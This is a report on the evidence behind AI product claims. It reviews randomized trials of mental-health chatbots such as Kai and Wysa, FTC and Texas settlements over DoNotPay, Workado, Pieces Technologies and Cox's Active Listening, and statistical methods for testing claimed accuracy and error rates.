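The most informative trial of 2026 tested Kai, a chatbot built on a language model. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list, and analyzed the results by intention to treat.

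At the end of the trial, Kai's users scored 1.99 points lower on the PHQ-9 than the waiting-list group. This is about the same as the 2-point advantage in the Quillow example, although these students started with much milder symptoms, averaging 7.9. They also scored 2.15 points lower than the waiting-list group on the GAD-7, a 21-point anxiety scale. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress didn't differ among the three groups.

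Kai also outperformed group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. This is nearly the same as its 2.15-point lead over waiting, which suggests that students in group therapy were no less anxious than those who got nothing. Outperforming a treatment that didn't work in this trial is no evidence that Kai can match one that does. HCPLive reported that Kai and group therapy didn't differ on depression after statistical adjustment.

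HCPLive also reported that, among students who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 57.9 percent of Kai's users fell below the clinical threshold, against 14.4 percent in group therapy and 9.8 percent on the waiting list. A count like this can exaggerate a modest improvement, because a student who moves from just above the threshold to just below it counts the same as one who recovers. Still, the gap is wide, and researchers with no stake in the result should try to replicate it, because Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company behind Kai.

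Other trials went less well. Researchers in London tested Wysa with patients waiting for talking therapy from the National Health Service. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* reports that they screened 2,161 patients and randomized 76, of whom 30 dropped out. Over 12 weeks, depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points with Wysa and 2.59 without it. A trial this small can't rule out a real benefit. But if the researchers had measured only the Wysa group, they could have credited the app with a 2.6-point change.

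*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a specialized therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT, which many people would use instead. The trial randomly assigned 185 adults to a chatbot built around solution-focused therapy, to ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users had somewhat better scores, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. If scores varied as much as in the Quillow example, a trial with about 60 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of 3 points or more. The result therefore can't show that ChatGPT is just as good, but it also doesn't support advertising specialized apps as better than ChatGPT.

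In another trial, giving new and expectant mothers access to a generative chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a full year, according to *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) and *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026). It is harder to show a benefit when a chatbot is offered to everyone in a population, because many of them may have few symptoms to reduce and some may hardly open the app. But this is also closer to what happens when a health system or an employer buys a chatbot.

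### How the comparison group changes the answer

In the meta-analysis *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) pooled the results of trials with university students, keeping trials with different comparison groups separate.

Compared with a waiting list or a low-intensity alternative such as reading material, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44. All three depression comparisons in that pool used waiting lists. If the standard deviation on the PHQ-9 is 6 points, an effect of 0.41 is about 2.5 points. The Woebot trial with the e-book would have added an information-only comparison, but Shao and colleagues couldn't pool its results in the form they were reported. That trial found an effect of 0.44 on depression, which suggests that, for depression at least,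 a chatbot's advantage over an e-book is similar to its advantage over a waiting list.

The advantage disappeared when the comparison group also used a chatbot. In two British trials, students used either MYLO, a program that helps people think through a problem, or ELIZA, a much simpler program from the 1960s. The pooled difference in depression was 0.17 in ELIZA's favor. The confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from a moderate advantage for MYLO to a large one for ELIZA, so the trials don't establish which is better.

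Subtracting one result from the other doesn't show that conversation accounts for the whole effect, because MYLO wasn't among the chatbots in the waiting-list pool and might have done poorly there too. Shao and colleagues rated the waiting-list evidence as low certainty and the chatbot-against-chatbot evidence as very low. The comparison does show that an effect measured against a waiting list can't support a claim that a particular chatbot is better than a cheaper one.

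Pooled results also depend on which trials reviewers include. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a November 2026 meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative chatbots. The meta-analysis found an effect of 0.21 on depression, which was no longer statistically significant under a more cautious method, and no significant effect on anxiety. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and only two had a low risk.

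*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect of 0.40 on depression across ten studies and 0.03, close to zero, on anxiety across eight. The Kai trial suggests a benefit for anxiety, so the question remains open, but Quillow's company could hardly cite the literature as a whole to support the claim "reduces anxiety".

An average across products is a poor guide to any one of them. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* pooled 11 trials and found an average effect of 0.46, but the expected range for the effect in a new, similar trial ran from a very large benefit to moderate harm.

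### From the trial to the product on sale

A company with a good trial can still claim too much, because its customers may differ from the participants. Kai's trial excluded students with severe psychiatric disorders and those already in therapy. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbot effectively treats depression, anxiety, eating disorders* reported that none of Therabot's participants took medication for their condition. In contrast, more than a third of Ash's users were on psychiatric drugs. Volunteers are also unusually willing to talk to a chatbot. In the London trial, 99 of the 625 invited patients agreed to take part. App stores don't screen customers, so a claim to relieve "depression" also reaches people whom the researchers would have excluded.

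Few trials run long enough to support a claim of lasting relief. Campbell describes a 2024 meta-analysis of 18 trials, with about 3,500 participants, in which chatbots helped over the first weeks but had no significant effect on depression or anxiety three months later. Therabot's effects lasted to eight weeks, which is encouraging but short of three months. Dropout makes later results harder to trust. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, a companion paper on the Kai trial, reports that 64 percent of participants completed the three-month follow-up, though it gives the number of participants as 977 instead of 995.

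Ash's users had an average depression score of 9.41 at 12 months, lower than at ten weeks. But only 35 percent of them had at least one session in the second half of that year, and the typical participant sent no messages during that time. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether a few weeks of Ash did lasting good or these people would have felt better a year later without it.

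When a company turns a chatbot's trial into a slogan, it is easy to forget the people who supervised the chatbot. Clinicians monitored Therabot's replies throughout its trial. Kai has a human support team on call day and night, and the system alerts them when it detects acute distress, EurekAlert! reported. Such a trial tests a chatbot under human supervision, so a company that removes the supervisors can't assume it will get the same result. Heinz drew this lesson from the Therabot trial, warning that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health."

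The company may also have replaced the language model since the trial. The newer model may well be more capable, but it could also be more agreeable, more talkative or more reluctant to discuss suicide, and any of these might affect whether people recover. When Woebot's company built a generative version of its chatbot, its researchers ran a new randomized trial rather than assume the old results would carry over. Campellone, Flom and colleagues report the trial in *Safety and User Experience*.

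A company cannot use another company's trial results to support claims about its own product. *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (VTDigger, August 2026) described Therabot as still a research project. App makers who say that generative AI therapy works are usually selling a product other than Therabot.

### Which claims survive

Trials of some chatbots can support a narrow version of the claim **"reduces symptoms."** The Kai trial supports the claim that distressed students who used Kai for 12 weeks ended up about 2 points lower on a 27-point depression scale than students who waited. Therabot's trial would support a similar claim about adults with diagnosed depression over eight weeks. Judging whether a 2-point difference matters takes expertise in depression, and the answer may differ for someone who starts at 8 and someone who starts at 20.

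Ash's evidence supports only the statement that its users' scores fell. Most readers of a sales page would take that to mean that Ash caused the drop, which nobody has tested. The trials found no benefit for Wysa's patients in London or for new mothers.

These trials don't support the claim that a chatbot "works as well as a therapist," because none of them compared a chatbot with one-to-one therapy. The comparisons with group therapy don't support it either, since Woebot's lacked basic statistics and the therapy groups in Kai's did not reduce anxiety.

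Companies and researchers often cite the working alliance, meaning the patient's sense of a bond with the therapist and of agreement about goals. Users of Therabot and Ash rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as people rate theirs with human therapists. Patients who report a stronger alliance do tend to improve more, but a patient can like a therapist and stay depressed. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* quotes the Kai researchers as saying their chatbot was "likely best suited as an adjunct or early intervention tool".

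Trials of this kind are poorly suited to testing whether a chatbot is **"safe in a crisis"**, because they usually exclude the people most likely to have one. Hull and colleagues excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts serious enough to need urgent referral. Ash's software flagged 76 of its 7,493 sessions for possible crisis content, and clinicians confirmed that it had directed all of those users to suitable help. The researchers also checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed crises and found none.

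That is only partly reassuring, because finding no missed crises in 1,200 is still compatible with about 17 in the whole set. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis and colleagues (2026) audited 20,000 real conversations and found none about suicide that should have been escalated but wasn't. However, several of the researchers work for Slingshot, and the conversations came only from users who had agreed to share their data. An audit of transcripts also can't show what people did after being directed to a crisis line, so it can't show that they stayed safe.

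Scripted tests let researchers study how chatbots handle crises without endangering anyone. Hull and colleagues switched off Ash's safety software and gave its model ten difficult prompts on subjects such as delusions and suicidal thoughts, 100 times each. The model responded acceptably 87.7 percent of the time, within the range reported for human therapists. The product on sale has additional safeguards, so it should do better, but its safety depends heavily on them because the model alone failed about one time in eight.

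Average benefit doesn't show that a chatbot is safe, because it could help most users and harm a few. In the Ash study, 5 of the 217 people who answered at six weeks had become measurably more depressed. Without a comparison group, we can't tell whether Ash caused some cases of worsening or prevented others. Other kinds of chatbot may be more dangerous. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an experiment in which simulated vulnerable users talked to popular character-based chatbots and deteriorated in 34 percent of conversations. Results from simulated users may not hold for patients, but they are a good reason to look for harm as deliberately as for benefit. On the present evidence, a company could describe what its chatbot does when it detects a crisis and how often it has done so, but it couldn't claim that the chatbot is safe.

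The evidence does not support calling Ash "clinically proven," because its supporting study had no control group. Outside experts also called an early version of Ash's safety evaluation rudimentary, according to a STAT report quoted by ClearHealthCosts. Nor does the evidence support the claim for therapy chatbots as a class, because reviewers rate its overall certainty as low or very low.

The company that makes Kai has the best case. Its trial was large, randomized and properly analyzed, and one such trial may be enough to support a claim if specialists accept it. But the lead researcher works for the company, the students knew whether they had the chatbot or were on a waiting list, and they reported their own symptoms. A careful company would say "tested in a randomized trial of 995 students" and give the result. It would need a second, independent trial, preferably against another chatbot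 or an effective treatment, before it could say "proven" with much confidence.

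## What have regulators required of AI tools sold as accurate or as expert as a professional?

A randomized trial can test whether a chatbot relieves depression, but lawyers have no equivalent for judging a demand letter, and no standard test determines whether a person or a machine wrote a blog post. The FTC and the states have handled claims about AI tools for these tasks one company at a time, mostly through consent orders and similar settlements, which bind a company without requiring it to admit wrongdoing. These settlements are the best guide to what regulators expect, although they leave many questions unanswered.

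### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC's *DoNotPay, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024), the company said the service could draft "ironclad" demand letters, write contracts and small-claims complaints, and appeal parking tickets. It also offered to check a small business's website for violations of federal and state law using only the business's email address, and said this could save the customer hundreds of thousands of dollars in legal fees.

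The company's website credited the Los Angeles Times with the remark that what the robot lawyer could do was "astonishingly similar" to what human lawyers do. The remark came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a blog that the newspaper hosts for young people.

DoNotPay made an equivalence claim, that its service works like a human lawyer, and apparently had nothing to support it. The FTC alleged that the company never tested whether the service performed at a lawyer's level, and never hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its documents and advice. The agency treated the equivalence claim as unsubstantiated, and alleged that the company's claim about checking websites was false or misleading.

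The FTC's *Decision and Order* of January 2025 bars DoNotPay from misrepresenting its ability to find legal violations on a website or to save customers legal fees. The company can again compare its service to a human lawyer if it first obtains competent and reliable evidence that the comparison is true. How much evidence it needs depends on the standards of the field. The order defines such evidence much as FTC staff do for health claims, but more loosely, because it also accepts evidence other than tests and studies if that evidence rests on professionals' expertise.

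In one plausible test, experienced lawyers would grade letters from the service and from human lawyers without knowing which were which. The order doesn't prescribe a test or specify how closely the service's work must match that of human lawyers.

The order covers more than legal services. It applies to any online service from DoNotPay that purports to do work that people with advanced training or creative talent traditionally do, and its examples include accounting, translation, photography, and psychological and veterinary services. If DoNotPay launched a rival to Quillow, the imaginary therapy chatbot, it would need evidence to advertise the product as equal to a therapist.

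DoNotPay neither admitted nor denied the allegations. It paid $193,000 and had to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order lasts 20 years. For five years after an ad last runs, the company must keep any test or complaint that casts doubt on the ad's claims.

Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require more of DoNotPay. The Electronic Privacy Information Center wanted clear disclaimers about mistakes in the service's legal advice, and the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted audits before release and throughout the product's life. The FTC (2025) declined both requests, replying that the ban on unsubstantiated claims was enough protection. This follows from the agency's case, which was about DoNotPay's claims, so the company can keep selling a document generator, even a mediocre one, as long as it describes the product honestly.

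Andrew Ferguson, then one of the FTC's five commissioners, welcomed that result. The State Bar of California had claimed that DoNotPay was engaged in the unauthorized practice of law, and Ferguson wrote a concurring statement partly to make clear that his vote didn't support the bar. He noted that the FTC doesn't enforce state licensing laws. He doubted that aggressively enforcing the "lawyers' monopoly" would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate legal advice, or honestly advertised one that did less.

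Ferguson's distinction is between advertising a product honestly and being allowed to do the work. A company could have excellent evidence for everything it says about its robot lawyer, and the product could still break a state's licensing law. But he was no more forgiving of the advertising than his colleagues were. He thought customers had probably relied on inadequate contracts and ineffective filings, which could have ruinous consequences. In a separate statement, Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, joined by then-chair Lina Khan, likewise stressed that the settlement did not mean consumers should stick to expensive professionals.

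### Workado's 98 percent

Workado advertised its detector for AI-written text as 98 percent accurate and said it had developed the tool with material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Inside Global Tech's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025) reports the FTC's allegation that Workado had trained it only on academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT. Its customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, which was not the kind of writing the tool had allegedly been trained on.

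The FTC didn't dispute that the underlying model could classify academic writing. The score of about 53 percent was for other kinds of text.

That score was far below the claimed 98 percent, but the FTC has described what it measures in two ways. The agency's April 2025 announcement called it the accuracy rate on "general-purpose content", which suggests a mixture of human and machine writing. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes it as the rate for non-academic text generated by AI. If the testers used only AI text, the tool missed nearly half of it, and the result doesn't show how often it would wrongly label human writing as AI-generated.

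The FTC's final *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars Workado from claiming that a detector is effective unless it has evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". As with DoNotPay, the evidence must meet the standards that experts in the field generally accept, and it must be scientific where those experts would expect that. The order doesn't define the three terms, but for a detector they mean that Workado needs to test enough passages, use passages that resemble what its customers submit, and test recently enough to support its current claims.

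Unlike DoNotPay's order, Workado's requires evidence to be timely. This makes sense for a detector, because the models that produce the text keep changing. A tool that could spot text from a 2023 model might miss text from a 2025 model. Workado must have adequate evidence each time it makes or repeats a claim, so it can't run one good test and advertise the result indefinitely. But the FTC set no expiry date and left the company to judge when a test has become too old.

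The order's list of required records may be its most useful part for other companies. Workado must keep its testing protocols, including why it chose particular methods and measures. It must keep the test data, with details of where the data came from and how much falls into each category. It must document any steps it took to keep training examples out of the test, and why it thinks the test data suit the way people will use the product. It must also keep its statistical analyses, including preliminary ones and tables of which kinds of text the tool got wrong.

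Keeping these records would have exposed the problem with the 98 percent claim, because anyone would have struggled to explain in writing why academic abstracts were a fair test for a marketing tool.

The FTC's published analysis also describes a requirement that, within a day of making a claim, Workado post a statement on its website explaining the evidence for it. That would let customers judge the evidence for themselves, but the requirement is missing from both the final order and the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) as the agency proposed it in April. The only mention is a cross-reference to a nonexistent "Public Statement" provision, perhaps left over from an earlier draft.

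The Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the FTC to make Workado disclose its tools' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, and it also declined requests for independent testing. Customers therefore have no right under the order to see the evidence behind a new accuracy figure, though the FTC can demand it.

The FTC didn't make Workado pay anything, but it required the company to email its subscribers that the FTC believed Workado had no proof of its accuracy claims. The FTC dictated the wording of the email, which included a line hoping that subscribers would use the tool to improve their writing.

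### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and drafts clinical notes. A hallucination in a summary could be an allergy the patient doesn't have or a drug nobody prescribed. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. It also advertised that its software writes notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to".

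In August 2023, Pieces Technologies (2023) announced a hallucination rate of "<.001" in a heading and less than 0.1 percent in the text. Both mean less than one in 1,000. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law* reports that the company's later advertising included the figure "<.001%". The added percent sign makes the claimed rate a hundred times lower, at less than one in 100,000.

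The difference may reflect real progress. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that the rate was improving rapidly and would soon be below one in a million. But a hospital manager could easily have read the two figures as the same. Over the million summaries Pieces had produced by then, the older rate would allow almost 1,000 severe errors and the newer one fewer than ten.

The 2023 announcement also contrasted the company's rate with studies in which as many as 10 percent of patient records contained serious factual errors. The comparison suggests that the software is far more reliable than people, but it is fair only if both figures count the same kinds of error in the same kind of document. A summary is much shorter than a patient's whole record.

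Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton investigated Pieces under the state's consumer-protection law and announced a settlement in September 2024. At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The Texas Attorney General's press release (2024) states that the advertised metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. It doesn't estimate the true figures, so the public still can't tell how far off the metrics were.

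Pieces denied any wrongdoing. In a statement to The HIPAA Journal, published in *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, it said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately and that the agreement did not mention the safety of its products. It added that there is no industry-wide system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries.

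Pieces has a point about the missing standard. Two careful doctors could disagree about whether a wrong admission date is a severe error, and a narrow definition of "severe" can make almost any product look good. That is a reason to publish the definition next to the error rate. The missing standard also doesn't explain how Pieces could be so sure of such a low rate. To be reasonably confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, clinicians would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors.

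The settlement requires Pieces to explain clearly what any metric it advertises means and how it calculated the figure. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate the claim. Pieces must also disclose any financial arrangements with people who endorse its products.

Pieces must also give its hospital customers documentation of the data and models behind the product, its intended use, its known risks and limits, and the kinds of misuse that make errors more likely. The documentation must help staff watch for patterns of inaccuracy. This requirement fits poorly with the slogan, because a nurse who understands the risk of errors will want to check the software's notes, which were meant to save nurses the work of writing them.

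Texas thus required the kind of customer disclosure that the FTC declined to order from DoNotPay and Workado. But Pieces paid nothing, and its obligations end after five years instead of 20. The company told The HIPAA Journal that the state could lift them after one year. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* explains that a breach would be prima facie evidence of a violation of the consumer-protection law, which a court would accept as proof unless Pieces could rebut it.

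### Selling to businesses

Business customers, including hospitals, have become central to these cases. DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026) counts 13 FTC cases since 2024 over "AI washing", which means exaggerating or inventing a product's use of AI. Seven of the latest eight involved claims made to other businesses. The count depends on the definition, and *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (Fleischaker, 2026) puts more than a dozen such cases in 2025 alone.

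The thirteenth case on DLA Piper's list concerned a product called Active Listening, which Cox Media Group and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, sold to small businesses from 2023. They said AI picked up relevant conversations through phones and other smart devices and used them to aim ads at people in the customer's area. According to the FTC, the service used no voice data, and the companies instead bought email lists from data brokers and resold them at a large markup. The FTC also said the lists didn't match the areas customers had chosen.

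The companies also claimed that the people they listened to had opted in, because everyone accepts an app's terms of service. The FTC rejected that reasoning. It also noted that the product, which Cox had deceived its customers about, would have broken the law if it had worked.

Under the final orders of August 26, 2026, Cox pays $880,000 and the other two firms pay $25,000 each. The orders ban the companies from misrepresenting their marketing services, voice data, consent and geographic targeting. PPC Land's *Cox Media Group faces 20 years of FTC oversight* reports that for 20 years the companies must create records of their claims and keep evidence on both sides, including anything that tends to show they have breached the orders. None of the companies admitted wrongdoing.

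Active Listening was a much easier case than DoNotPay or Workado because the listening service did not exist, so nobody had to decide how accurate it must be. The case still shows why business customers may need protection. A plumber who buys advertising cannot practically check whether the seller's algorithm exists, and even a hospital with its own experts would find it expensive to verify a rate of one error in 100,000.

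### When a supplier answers for someone else's deception

Cox had bought Active Listening from MindSift and sold it under its own brand. The FTC charged both smaller firms with a second violation for giving Cox the marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions that misled its buyers. Under this legal theory, called "means and instrumentalities", a company breaks the law by giving another company the means to deceive people, even if it never communicates with those people itself.

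The FTC had stretched the same theory much further against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. Its December 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any service for generating customer reviews or testimonials. The agency set the order aside a year later. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first FTC action to carry out a White House plan to review past orders that burden AI innovation.

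The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* accepted three situations in which a supplier can be liable under this theory: it provides deceptive marketing material, as MindSift allegedly did; it sells something inherently deceptive; or it knows, or has reason to know, that its customer will use the product to break the law. Rytr fit none of them. Its tool could help customers draft honest reviews, and the FTC had never alleged that anyone published a fake one. Ferguson had objected in his dissent that the original theory would also condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

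The case against Rytr was arguably stronger than the pencil comparison suggests. Unlike a pencil, Rytr could write a detailed account of a product its user had never tried, and some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. Still, the agency ordered a ban on the feature without alleging that any consumer had read a fake review, which is a weak basis for a ban.

The reversal does little to help a company that exaggerates what its own AI can do. Rytr's case concerned what customers might write with the tool, and in the same document as the reversal, the FTC cited its DoNotPay order as an example of proper enforcement. Suppose the firm that supplies Quillow's language model calls it "as good as a therapist" in a brochure for Quillow's company, which copies the phrase onto its website. If no evidence supports the claim, both companies could be liable. If the supplier only provides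 the model and honestly describes its limits, Quillow's company alone would normally be responsible for the claim.

### Reviewers, rivals and investors

The National Advertising Division, an industry body, also reviews national ads and recommends changes. Its decisions aren't legally binding, but regulators and opposing lawyers read them. In December 2025 the division examined a baby monitor advertised as "AI-Powered" and able to detect crying and laughing. Katten reports that the maker could support the "AI-Powered" claim because the monitor contained an AI chip. But the monitor was about 89 percent accurate for laughter and 78 percent for crying in internal tests, and it worked only at certain distances with the baby in view.

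The division thought parents might take the detection claims as a promise of safety, and recommended that the maker clearly disclose the limits. Unlike DoNotPay, the maker had tested its product, but it hadn't told parents what the tests found.

The division has also criticized productivity claims based on users' impressions. If 80 percent of office workers say an AI assistant saves them time, that shows only that they think it does. To measure the time saved, the maker would have to time comparable work with and without the assistant, and count the time people spend correcting its mistakes.

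Under the Lanham Act, a federal statute, a business can sue over a competitor's false or misleading advertising if it is likely to suffer harm, without waiting for a regulator to act. Troutman Pepper Locke's *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) explains that a judge may halt the ads before trial, and will presume that customers were deceived if a claim is literally false, such as "AI-powered" on a product with no AI. For vaguer words like "intelligent", the business suing typically needs a consumer survey to show deception.

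A competitor that sues over an advertising claim has to show that the claim was false or misleading, while the FTC can win by showing that the advertiser lacked evidence for it. A competitor suing DoNotPay might therefore have needed to test the company's robot lawyer. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke says competitors are increasingly willing to bring such cases over AI, but it doesn't name any that have been decided.

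The largest sum so far is the proposed $250 million settlement that Apple agreed to in May 2026 with people who had bought iPhones advertised with AI features that weren't yet available. Eligible buyers could receive between $25 and $95 per device. The settlement is more than 200 times the combined amount that DoNotPay, Cox and Cox's partners paid the FTC, but it covers about 37 million phones.

Securities law protects investors from the same exaggerations. The Securities and Exchange Commission brought its first AI-washing cases in 2024, against investment advisers who had misrepresented their use of AI, and Fleischaker reports that shareholders filed several class actions in 2026. A company that exaggerates its product's accuracy can therefore face legal claims over its sales page and also over an earnings call where an executive repeats the exaggeration.

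### What no court has decided

DoNotPay, Workado, Pieces and Cox all settled, so no judge weighed the evidence for their claims. The FTC needs only "reason to believe" that a company broke the law before it issues a complaint, and a consent order binds only the company that signed it. Other companies study these orders to learn what the agency wants, but a court could decide that the law requires less.

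The hardest question is whose standards apply. The DoNotPay and Workado orders both rely on what is generally accepted in the "relevant fields." That phrase has a fairly settled meaning in medicine, though the pomegranate-juice company still disputed it up to a federal appeals court. A robot lawyer belongs to at least two fields, computer science and law. Computer scientists might accept a high score on a set of test questions, while lawyers might want to know whether the demand letters got people their money back, though many would add that human lawyers aren't measured that way either.

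Pieces raises a similar problem. If experts have never agreed on what counts as a severe hallucination, a court would have no accepted method to check the company's work against. It would have to decide whether a company may invent its own measure and advertise the result, and how much the company must explain about that result.

Settling usually makes sense for both sides. A company avoids years of litigation for a modest payment or none, although each later breach of an FTC order can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088. The FTC gets money it might otherwise struggle to obtain. DLA Piper notes that without a settlement in the Cox case, the FTC would have needed to win an order through its own administrative process, then file a second case in federal court.

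That process is now in doubt because the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ruled in March that the FTC can't use an in-house judge to decide claims of deceptive advertising. The court threw out the FTC's order against Intuit over its ads for "free" tax software. GALA's *Intuit v. FTC Reshapes Deceptive Advertising Enforcement Authority* notes that the court didn't decide whether the ads were deceptive. The ruling binds only one region, but the FTC Act lets a company appeal wherever it used the disputed practice, so a national advertiser could often choose that court.

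Consent orders should survive, because the companies agreed to them. Contested cases are more likely to go straight to federal judges, who would have to decide what counts as adequate evidence for an AI tool. A company that had seriously tested its claim would have the most reason to contest a case, whereas DoNotPay, which allegedly had done no testing, had little evidence to show a judge.

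## How can an accuracy or equivalence claim be tested?

A company that hopes to defend an accuracy claim in court has to test it first, so the claim must be specific enough for a test to disprove. "Reliable legal answers" is too vague. The company could instead claim that its tool correctly answers at least 90 percent of the employment-law questions small businesses ask, with a source that supports each answer. This claim can be tested because it specifies the task, the users and the accuracy rate.

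The company then has to decide what counts as an error. A legal tool can invent a court case or cite a real one that doesn't support its statement. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues for counting both, because a real citation doesn't make a legal claim reliable. Omissions are harder to catch. Williams (2026) points out in *From Process to Evidence* that a lawyer can check a citation against the record but can find a missing case only by redoing the research.

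An accuracy figure also depends on whether the company counts errors per statement or per answer. If 2 percent of a tool's statements are wrong and the errors fall at random, an answer with ten statements has an 18 percent chance of containing at least one error. The same tool is 98 percent accurate by the first count and 82 percent by the second. The figure also depends on whether refusals are counted. A tool that declines 60 of 100 questions and gets 38 of the other 40 right is correct on 95 percent of the questions it answers, but on only 38 percent of the questions people ask.

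Users' complaints are a poor substitute for a definition of error, just as star ratings were poor evidence that the blood-pressure app was accurate. *StudentBench* (2026), a study of AI tutoring for the GRE graduate-school admissions test, found that students disputed one model's answers to about 11 percent of the quantitative practice problems they answered, but the disputed answers were not necessarily wrong.

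The best test questions are a random sample of those real users ask. Questions written by lawyers may be too easy for a tool sold to the public. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that people without lawyers often use everyday words or start from popular misconceptions, and warns that a model may build its answer on the user's mistake.

Before running the test, the company should write down the passing mark, the number of cases and the product's settings. Otherwise, it could keep changing them until the product passes. Researchers often file such a plan publicly before they collect data, a practice called preregistration.

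Someone with no stake in the result should grade the answers without knowing which product or person wrote them. Two graders should score at least some of the same answers, because experts disagree. In *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), three attorneys graded the same 341 items and agreed about 83 percent of the time. With that much disagreement, a claim of "99 percent accurate" would be hard to interpret.

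Finally, the company should report a 95 percent confidence interval along with the score. If a tool gets 98 of 100 answers right, the interval runs from about 93 percent to just over 99. If it gets 980 of 1,000 right, the interval runs from about 97 to 99. If the company claims "at least 90 percent", the whole interval should lie above 90.

### Why a 98 percent detector can be wrong about a quarter of its flags

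Suppose Workado's detector for AI-written text had been as good as advertised. It flags 98 percent of AI-written texts (its sensitivity) and clears 98 percent of human-written ones (its specificity). An editor runs 10,000 submissions through it, and 5 percent of them are AI-written.

The detector flags 490 of the 500 AI-written texts. It also wrongly flags 2 percent of the 9,500 human-written texts, which is another 190. Of the 680 texts it flags, 490 are AI-written, or about 72 percent:

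0.98 × 0.05 / (0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95) ≈ 0.72

If the editor rejects every flagged text, more than a quarter of the rejected writers will have done nothing wrong. The detector's overall accuracy is 98 percent whatever the mix of texts, but the share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate, meaning the share of texts in the pile that are AI-written. 98 percent of flags would be correct if half the texts were AI-written, but only a third would be correct if 1 percent were.

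Overall accuracy can also flatter a useless product. In the editor's pile, a detector that never flagged anything would be 95 percent accurate.

Many customers would probably read "98 percent accurate" as a 98 percent chance that a flagged text is AI-written. A seller could avoid misleading them by publishing both error rates and the share of flags that would be correct for a typical customer. It could also truthfully advertise the more favorable figure that 99.9 percent of the texts the detector clears in the editor's pile are human-written.

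### How many cases it takes to show that errors are rare

Pieces Technologies advertised a severe error rate of less than one in 100,000. Testing that claim requires a different calculation, because a test of ordinary size would probably find no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below p, the company needs enough consecutive error-free cases to bring this chance down to 5 percent, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, n is very close to 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. By this rule, supporting Pieces' rate would take about 300,000 consecutive summaries without a severe error.

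A single error raises the requirement to about 474,000 cases. Even a product with half the advertised error rate, or one error in 200,000 cases, would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 300,000 cases without an error. The rule also assumes that the graders catch every error. If they miss half, the company needs about 600,000 cases with no detected errors.

Checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take one clinician more than 12 years of full-time work. A more modest claim, such as an error rate below one in 1,000, needs only about 3,000 summaries checked with no errors found.

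### The Stanford test of "hallucination-free" legal research

Legal research tools show how much these choices matter, because their makers advertised boldly and outsiders then tested the tools. In 2023 and 2024, several companies said they had largely solved the problem of invented law by using retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software searches a legal database and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said its tool "does not make up facts".

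For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues wrote 202 questions and preregistered them in March 2024. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar-exam preparation. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 covered simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers graded every answer by hand. A fourth person, who hadn't seen the original grades, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade on 85 percent of them.

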